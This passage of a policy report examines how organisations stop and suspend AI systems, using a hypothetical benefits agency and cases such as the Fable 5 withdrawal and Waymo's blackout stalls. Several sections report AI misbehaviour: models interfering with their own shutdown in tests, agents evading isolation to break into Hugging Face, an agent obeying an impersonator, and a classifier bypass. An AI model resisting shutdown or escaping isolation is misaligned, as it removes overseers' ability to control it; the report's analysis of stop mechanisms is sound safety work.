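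Google has since promised to make Service Control "fail open", which means that if a check breaks, requests go through without it. In effect, the broken check is switched off automatically. This suits a quota check, where the worst result is that some customers use too much for a while. At the benefits agency, failing open would mean paying every claim whenever the model broke down, and the agency might prefer to make people wait.

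### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In the most recent case, the order to switch the system off came from outside the company that ran it. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defence against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon reported this to the government on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' reconstruction, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

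The government called Anthropic at 1pm Eastern time the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not take them down until it had a legal order, which arrived at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm, less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the call.

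The order covered only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Like the benefits agency that cannot tell which claims a fault affects, it lacked the data to limit the stop to those covered.

Anthropic's older models kept the service running. The best record of how a dependent business coped is a note that GitHub (2026) added on 12 June to its announcement of Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, but Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were still available. Developers choose a model from a menu in Copilot, so they could pick another one. GitHub did not publish how many developers switched, or how much worse their work went with a weaker model. It had offered Fable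 5 for only three days, through a gradual rollout, and business customers had to turn it on themselves, so few of them can have come to rely on it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because they said it disarmed defenders. An older model was a poor fallback for defenders who needed capabilities that only the new models had.

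The restart took 19 days and came in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, at first on Anthropic's own products and later through other companies' cloud platforms. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so that model now serves as a fallback for individual requests too. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that this reopening proceeded in steps and depended on evidence, and that existing legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the reopening stage.

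It is doubtful whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses as Fable 5. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model the company tested could do this too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. The government published no specific finding. A source familiar with its thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. The episode is still good evidence that a supplier can withdraw its best model in an evening and keep serving its customers.

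### How far the cases generalise

In all four cases the fallback existed before anyone needed it, but only Google seems to have planned for the specific switch-off it carried out.

| System | Time to switch off | What carried the service | Why it was ready | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | 3 to 4 weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | Doctors and nurses | They had never stopped looking for sepsis | Date and conditions unpublished |
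| Exam grading | 4 days after the results | Teachers' grades | Schools had already submitted them | Exams in 2022, old grading level in 2023 |
| Google's quota check | 40 minutes | Requests without the new check | Service Control had worked that way until two weeks before | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the worst region |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under 5 hours after the order | Anthropic's older models | Customers were still using them | 19 days for Fable 5 |

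Three of the four systems were also very new. Ofqual was using its model to award grades for the first time, Google's check was two weeks old and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The hospital had used its sepsis model for longer, but alongside staff rather than in place of them. None of the cases therefore tests the situation that should worry the benefits agency most, in which a model has done the work for years and the caseworkers who used to do it have retired or forgotten how. To prepare for that, or for suddenly losing a supplier, the agency needs more than a way to switch the model off.

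This section includes these four cases because each had a fallback, so they can show that deactivation sometimes protects a service but not how often it does. Suppose that nine in ten shutdowns go well where there is a fallback and one in ten where there is none. If only a fifth of organisations have a fallback, the overall success rate is 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), but somebody who had studied only shutdowns with a fallback would expect 90%.

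These percentages are invented. A real estimate would need a list of attempted shutdowns, including those after which the service collapsed. Even that list would omit the organisations that never tried, which may be the majority, since Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI.

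## How is a running system suspended safely?

An organisation that suspends a system has to choose what to stop and how abruptly. The benefits agency could stop its model from handling one type of claim, but that might miss part of the fault. It could instead cut the power to the computers that run the model, which would also stop unrelated work. Either way, the agency will have some half-finished claims to deal with.

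### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes stops at many levels, from the hardware that runs an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch but may not own the technology or have developed it. The table applies this idea to the benefits agency, assuming a supplier runs the model for it in a rented data centre.

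| Level | What stops | Who holds the switch | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of case | Housing claims go to a queue instead of the model | The agency's claims team | Correct decisions on housing claims |
| Feature | The software no longer sends the model's refusals automatically | The agency's engineers | Correct refusals, which now wait for a caseworker |
| Credential | The model's account can no longer write to the payment system | The agency's security team | Any other program that shares the account |
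| Model version | The supplier withdraws the version with the fault | The supplier | Other customers who use that version |
| Network connection | The agency blocks all traffic to and from the supplier | The agency's network staff | Everything else the supplier provides, perhaps including the logs |
| Hardware | The data centre cuts power to the machines | The data centre's operator | Other programs on those machines, and any records not yet saved |

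The interventions in the lower rows are usually more disruptive, but not always. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a stop at the network level can block one address or many, and a stop at the hardware level can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. They advise officials to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it has worked. A company can block one malicious customer by closing that customer's access, but stopping an AI system that has escaped unnoticed from a test environment may take several broad interventions at once.

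Regulators can also order partial suspensions. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to the cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo could still carry passengers on other roads.

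### How abruptly to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop halts the machine under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on, so that it can resume quickly. A controlled stop can be faster than cutting the power. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, whereas a powered brake could stop it in seconds.

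At the agency, cutting power to the model's server would be a category 0 stop. Letting the model finish its current claim and then revoking its access would be category 1. Pausing it with its access intact would be category 2, which suits routine maintenance but is risky if the software that does the pausing might be faulty.

How abruptly a system can safely stop depends on what it is doing and what depends on it. Perez distinguishes four patterns of stopping. The simplest is an escalator, where anybody can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe. People may still fail to press it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the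 same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

Perez's second pattern is the process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A chemical reactor holds hot material under pressure, and shutting a valve at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction. Trained operators therefore follow a written shutdown sequence, and automatic controls bring the plant to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a threshold.

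The third pattern is the railway, where stopping one train endangers the trains behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard a charge explode and then saw no signal had to treat that as a danger signal. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver decides where to stop, because passengers can get out more safely at the next platform.

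Perez's fourth pattern covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision by operating other software. They combine the earlier difficulties and may also act to get around the stop. The agency's model is not an agent. It is most like a process plant because it has work in progress, but it also resembles a railway in that other systems rely on its output.

### Suspending the agency's model

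Suppose the agency has built its switches and a duty manager decides to suspend the model at eleven on a Monday morning. The model has been deciding 500 claims an hour since nine, so it has decided 1,000 claims. Letters for 600 have gone out, and the other 400 are waiting in the print queue.

The manager first stops new claims from reaching the system. These claims should go into a holding queue that records when each one arrived, because a claimant's entitlement may start from that date. If the software rejected them instead, people would have to apply again and might lose money.

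Staff then deal with the work in progress. It is usually best to finish tasks that would do more harm half done than completed, and to freeze the rest. Staff should let a payment finish if it has reached the bank but not the agency's ledger, because the agency may otherwise pay it twice. They can hold the 400 unsent letters or, if the fault only causes wrongful refusals, send the approvals and hold the rest.

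Next, the security team revokes the credentials that let the model write to the payment and letter systems. This is equivalent to removing the power at the end of a category 1 stop. Revoking them first could cut off payments halfway. However, an orderly stop gives the model more time to do harm. At its usual error rate of 2%, the model makes 10 wrong decisions an hour, so an orderly stop that takes half an hour allows about five. If a fault had raised the rate to 20%, it would allow about 50. If the model were emptying the agency's bank account, the team should revoke the credentials at once and sort out the broken payments afterwards.

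Engineers must also cancel scheduled tasks. The agency might have a program that reassesses old claims overnight and another that restarts the model whenever it stops responding. Unless somebody switches off the restart program, it will undo the suspension.

Dependent systems also need a signal that the system has stopped. Suppose a city housing office receives a file of approved claims from the agency every evening. If Monday's file is empty, the office's software may treat everyone as ineligible for help with rent. The two offices should agree in advance how to handle an empty or missing file, just as the railway has a rule for missing signals. The safest response here is probably to make no changes.

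Finally, someone has to confirm that decisions have stopped, preferably by checking the systems that receive them. A second copy of the model may still be running on a backup server even if a screen shows that the model is off. If the payment and letter systems receive no decision made after the stop, and a test claim stays in the holding queue, the manager can be fairly confident that the suspension worked. Overnight tasks will not show up until the next morning, so staff should check again then. They should also save the logs before anyone cuts power to a server, because an abrupt cut can corrupt them.

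This procedure assumes that the agency knows what depends on its model running. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. The agency could make a similar mistake by suspending its model if the model also renewed existing benefits at the end of each month. A safe state would then require somebody to extend those benefits before they lapsed.

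### Paying everyone, nobody or some

While the model is off, the agency needs a rule for undecided claims. It can fail open, as Google now plans for its quota check to do, and pay every claim provisionally. It can fail closed and pay no claim until someone has decided it. Or it can run in a reduced mode, paying or deciding some claims and holding the rest.

Suppose the suspension lasts five working days and 20,000 claims arrive in that time. Renewals make up 8,000 of them, and 95% of the renewals are valid. The other 12,000 are new claims, of which 6,400 are valid. In the reduced mode, the agency pays all renewals provisionally while caseworkers decide 5,000 of the new claims, with an error rate of 3%. For simplicity, assume caseworkers decide no claims in the other two modes.

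| Mode | Entitled people left waiting | Ineligible people paid provisionally | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing open | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Failing closed | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced mode | About 3,700 | 400 | 150 |

The reduced mode does well because it treats the two kinds of claim differently. Let p be the share of a group's claims that are valid, w the harm of making an entitled person wait, and m the harm of paying somebody who is not entitled. Paying the whole group provisionally then does less harm than holding it if

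p × w > (1 − p) × m

This holds for renewals if a wait is more than a nineteenth as harmful as a mistaken payment, and for new claims if it is more than seven-eighths as harmful. The harm of waiting grows with time, so the agency could hold new claims at first and begin to pay them provisionally after, say, two weeks. The agency should count the harm of mistaken payments to recipients as well as to the public purse, because people who have spent the money may end up in debt when the agency asks for it back.

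### When the stop itself does harm

A robotaxi has to choose a safe state within seconds and with incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

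Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car standing in traffic may cause another. Here it caused serious injury, and staying still would have been safer. A system that selects its own safe state can therefore select the wrong one if it has misread the situation.

Staying still can also be dangerous when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. However, so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and cars stood waiting for an answer.

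Even a modest excess of requests can cause long waits. If remote staff can answer 200 requests an hour and 300 arrive, 100 requests are still waiting after an hour, and the next car must wait half an hour. These numbers are hypothetical because Waymo has declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, is the fullest public account of the effects. Waymo had 829 cars in the area of the power cut between noon and 11pm, and they stalled 1,593 times for more than two minutes each. The car drove on by itself in 96% of cases, so somebody had to retrieve it in up to 64. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another obstructed firefighters at the substation where the power cut had started, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire.

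Waymo suspended its service at 5:55pm, more than three and a half hours after the fire crews' first call-out. It told the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots "in waves", Smart Cities Dive reports. This sequenced stop was a reasonable plan, but reported problems peaked between 6pm and 8pm. Suspending the service did not clear the cars already stuck in the road. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so Waymo might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if its software and remote staff treat each car as independent instead of coordinating the cars' movements, as a railway does with trains.

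The power cut alone would have disrupted traffic, and SFMTA, which wants stricter rules for robotaxis, acknowledges that the city's records cannot separate its effects from those of the cars. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Still, the city logged 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it believes that busy staff left many unrecorded.

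Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and said it had adjusted its driving software and trained more of its hotline staff, but similar problems recurred. On 4 July 2026 dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for standards on how driverless cars should operate during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

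Waymo had already reduced its fleet when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, and it paused the service at around 11am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the water disabled. A storm is easier to foresee than a substation fire, so the two stops are not a fair comparison. But whenever an operator has some warning, it can take cars off the road early so that fewer can be stranded.

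### Stopping AI agents

Suppose the benefits agency later buys an AI agent that follows up on missing documents. It emails claimants, books appointments and updates their files. Such an agent includes at least a language model, which produces instructions such as a request to send an email, and an ordinary program, which carries them out using the agency's accounts. The two often run on different companies' servers.

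Stopping one part can leave the other running. If the supplier stops the model, the program may still send the emails it has already queued. If the agency shuts down the program's server, someone or something may restart it elsewhere. If the agency blocks only the email account, the program may retry or send the messages through another channel. Perez counts at least six places where one can halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that none is sufficient alone. Halting an agent also does not recall sent emails or cancel booked appointments, so undoing those is a separate task.

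When agents work in a group, it may also be possible to interrupt them at the channel they use to communicate. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another communicated through a shared store of software components. Perez points out that someone could have interrupted them there. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, so it could not have asked OpenAI to halt the agents. OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

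Agents also leave operators less time to intervene. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model how a typical AI developer supervises agents that write its code. The paper finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective, and questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time. Some actions, such as deleting files, can do harm before a reviewer sees them, so it is safer to require permission beforehand than to rely on stopping the agent later.

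The stop mechanism also has to be outside the model, because the model may not follow a written instruction to shut down when asked if it conflicts with other instructions. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in artificial tests, which do not show how common this would be in ordinary use. The program that carries out the model's instructions is conventional software, so the agency can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This works only if the agent has no permission to change those controls, for example by issuing itself a new credential after the agency revokes the old one.

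### Protecting the switch

Anyone who gained control of the agency's switch could halt new benefits for thousands of people, or disable the switch just before attacking the model. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and so could have prevented a necessary shutdown. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down when no shutdown was needed.

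Misuse of a stop control can be simple. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

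AI agents can be too obedient as well as too resistant. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A separate system, rather than the agent, should check the sender's identity and whether that person may order this particular stop.

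Such checks take time, and the people closest to the danger may be unable to pass them. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stalled robotaxi with hand signals, then call the company through the car's speaker. They can move the car themselves only if the company releases control. During the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of the March hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on emergency crews to remove its cars.

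Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their permission. Blocking a stop order would then achieve little, because the chip would stop anyway when its permission ran out. But an attacker who blocked the renewals could shut down every system that relied on such chips, including systems that hospitals or power stations need.

The agency could instead match its checks to the damage that a false stop would do. One caseworker might be able to pause a single type of claim for an hour, while a full suspension would need two managers. Restarting the model should need at least as much authority as stopping it, since an attacker may want to bring a faulty system back. At 500 claims an hour, a model that got 20% of them wrong would make about 17 wrong decisions if finding the second manager took ten minutes. That delay is probably acceptable,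 because a false alarm would hold up 500 claims an hour. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so the same delay there would have cost about $100 million. A trading firm therefore has good reason to let one person stop the system and to review the decision afterwards.

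## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and who can stop them?

Nothing stopped the system in about four of every five recorded incidents of AI harm, according to Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit. When something did stop a system, it was usually a decision by a company, a regulator or a court, and seldom a cut-off built into the system.

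The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding instructions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither had access to the other's answers. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case or applied rules fixed in advance. If no rule fitted, the default was the answer that went against Perez's thesis, so a disputed stop, for example, counted as a stop.

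| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts |
| A regulator or government | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
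| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | The provider cuts off a system that depends on its services |
| A cut-off inside the system | 32 | The system halts automatically, in real time |
| Nothing | 972 | A security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping centre in 2016 and resumed its patrol |

"Nothing" includes cases where the system was later withdrawn. The shopping centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. This line is hard to draw consistently, since Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 does count as a stop, even though it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

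### What was missing

The models classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but not used. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but someone would first have had to build the technology or create the legal power. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology.

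COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after journalists had documented racial disparities in its scores. Perez argues that no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. However, Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using the scores with some cautions, so arguably the court could have stopped their use but declined to. The two models often disagreed about cases like this. They gave different answers on 273 of the 972 incidents, typically when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so.

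The pattern reverses when the harm was physical or the system was agentic, meaning it pursued a goal over several steps with little human supervision. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
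| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, all kinds of harm | 5 | 30 |

Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and some of the groups are small and mixed. Of the 51 physical harms with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 6 of the 30 agentic systems were software agents. The rest were mainly vehicles and robots, so the figures provide little evidence about the agents companies now use for office work.

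Agentic systems were also stopped more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. In the remaining 82 agentic incidents, nothing stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 35 of these, and in the other 47 (57%) a stop was available but nobody used it. The equivalent share for all kinds of system is 35%. The comparison is rough, because the default rule put many disputed cases in the "available" group, but it suggests that giving an agentic system a stop would often not have been enough.

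### How reliable the figures are

Although the database accepts near misses, an emergency brake that works and prevents injury usually goes unreported, so the 32 built-in stops must understate how often such devices work. The database also over-represents recent and visible harms, such as faked videos. The 80% figure therefore describes harms that became public, and nobody knows what share of all AI incidents these are.

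The coding adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.46) and on feasibility in 60% (kappa 0.32). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. These scores are modest, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and 5 needed correcting.

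The finding that most systems were not stopped also holds among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% of which had no stop.

The finding about missing authority is weaker because it depends on a coding rule. Perez told the models to classify the gap as legal when platforms spread faked images or other harmful AI-generated content, reasoning that the main thing missing is a duty to remove the material. One could equally call the gap technical, since Perez accepts in the instructions that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. The rule settled disagreements between the models in 78 cases, and when Perez counted those as technical, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But the models also applied the rule in their own coding, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 41%.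 Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how one classifies these harms.

### Who may order a stop

Perez names three conditions for stopping an AI system besides the technical means: somebody must have authority to order the stop, there must be a trigger, and it must be clear whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the danger, which Perez calls "epistemic standing". In June 2026 Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, but the company and the American government disagreed about who should decide, what evidence was enough and who had the last word on the models' safety. Perez's separate survey of AI laws found few that settle such questions.

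California's oil refineries have clearer rules. Under the state's refinery safety regulation, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. The qualified operator in charge may order one. All employees may also refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown.

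This division suits a plant in which an abrupt stop can cause an explosion. A contractor who smells gas is entitled to raise the alarm but may not know which valve to close first. The trigger is broad because it requires only a "process safety hazard", with no set probability or instrument reading. American federal rules also give emergency shutdown to qualified operators, but they give the worker who sees the hazard little more than the right to refuse dangerous work. Under the Californian rule, the operator does not have to follow a recommendation, but an investigator can later find out who asked for a stop and what happened next.

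Authority to stop work can be contentious because shutdowns are expensive. According to LAist, California's strict refinery rules followed a 2012 fire at a refinery in Richmond and a 2015 explosion in Torrance that nearly released a potentially deadly acid. An oil industry group sued to block the worker rules in 2019, calling them unclear and invalid. The state settled in 2024 and then amended its refinery safety rules. CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) describes a bill to write the existing worker protections into statute. The industry opposes the bill. The Office of Senator Lena Gonzalez lists stop-work procedures among the protections the bill would keep from being rolled back.

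The benefits agency could copy this arrangement by letting any caseworker, including temporary staff, recommend suspending the model for some or all claims. The duty manager could order the suspension, and the agency would record both the recommendation and the order. In a similar case at the University of Michigan's hospital, nurses complained about sepsis alerts and a committee with the authority to switch them off did so.

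Staff who raise an alarm also need a prompt answer. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground at Holland Park, and passengers pulled the alarm. It alerted the driver, as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a caseworker who recommends stopping a model and gets no reply may look for a riskier way to stop it, or may not report the next problem.

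Experts can misjudge a warning too. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure, and the operators blamed a familiar problem with what they believed was mostly water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The agency's engineers could make the same mistake by blaming every rise in errors on a known problem with scanned documents. Giving caseworkers standing provides a second source of evidence, but it only helps if someone takes that evidence seriously.

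### Why pilots seldom abandon a landing

Airline pilots have the authority to abandon a landing, a clear trigger for doing so and a well-practised procedure. An approach to a runway is "unstable" if the aircraft is outside set limits, such as for speed or rate of descent, below a given height. Airlines' policies then require a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) puts unstable approaches at about 4% of the total and estimates that only about 3% of these end in a go-around. At those rates, pilots would continue about 388 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000.

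Blajev and Curtis (2017) explain why in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, using two worldwide surveys, one of pilots and one of managers. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic, and they underestimated the risks of landing from an unstable approach. Managers were generally disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept it as normal.

The pilots may often have been right to continue. Flight crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots should go around only when continuing is the riskier choice, and accept that some guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. The 3% figure therefore reflects a badly set trigger as well as poor compliance. Even so, pilots who routinely ignore a trigger may also ignore it when continuing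 is dangerous.

Go-arounds could prevent many accidents, but how many is uncertain. A study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis infer that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. They appear to have multiplied the 83% by the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, which would assume that go-arounds could prevent the same share of other approach and landing accidents as of runway excursions.

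They recommend automatic alerts where airlines can install them, because an alert leaves less to the judgement of a pilot who is busy landing. They also want managers to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Managers at the benefits agency could likewise review each time the trigger was met and nobody suspended the model. If the duty managers usually had good reasons for not suspending it, the agency should change the trigger.

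### How much evidence justifies a stop

The principle that Blajev and Curtis state in words can also be a formula. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious fault, H the daily harm of continuing if it does, and C the daily cost of suspension, which the agency incurs whether or not there is a fault. Suspension is then worthwhile if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Suppose a fault would do £400,000 of harm a day, and suspension costs £40,000 a day in delays and extra staff time. The agency should then suspend the model if the probability of a fault is above 40,000 / 400,000, or 10%. At a probability of 5%, the expected harm of continuing is £20,000 a day, so the agency should keep the model running while it investigates. If a ready fallback cut the cost of suspension to £10,000 a day, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and the agency should suspend the model on the same evidence.

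It can therefore be right to stop a system that is probably working. If the agency always stopped at exactly 10%, nine in ten of its suspensions would be unnecessary, though each would still have been the right choice. Aviation regulators accept this when the stakes are high enough. In March 2019 China, the European Union and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause.

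Managers may apply a different threshold if they don't bear the harm. Wrong refusals mostly hurt claimants, while the agency pays for a suspension. If managers counted only a quarter of the £400,000, they would wait to suspend the system until the probability reached 40%. This is one reason to agree the trigger in advance, with people who will speak for the claimants, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

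A narrower stop needs less evidence because it costs less. Suppose the agency suspects a fault that affects only the 200 daily claims with a certain kind of payslip. Suspending the model for those claims might cost £2,000 a day. If the fault would do £100,000 of harm a day, the threshold is 2%. A broad stop needs evidence about everything it covers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order that did the same thing.

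The formula assumes that suspension removes all the harm. If the fallback would still cause half of it, the threshold doubles to 20%. The formula also assumes that each day of suspension costs the same, but long stops can have lasting effects. During the drilling suspension, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The hardest input to find is p, which the agency can estimate only by checking some of the model's decisions.

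### Setting an alarm

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 200 of the day's 4,000 decisions, and an alarm sounds if they find ten or more errors. At the usual error rate of 2% they find four on average. If the rate doubles to 4%, they find eight on average, which is still below the alarm level. The alarm therefore relies on chance variation from day to day. If r is the error rate and X the number of errors in the sample, the probability of an alarm on a given day is

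P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ (200 choose k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 9

The chance of an alarm on any working day is about 0.75% when the error rate r is 2% and about 28% when r is 4%. The agency would have a false alarm about once in 134 working days, or roughly twice a year. After the error rate doubled, the alarm would take an average of about 3.6 working days (1 / 0.28) to sound. In that time the model would make about 285 more wrong decisions than usual. The chance that the alarm would not sound in the first five days is 19%.

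A lower alarm level detects the fault sooner but produces more false alarms.

| Errors that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the error rate doubles | Extra wrong decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
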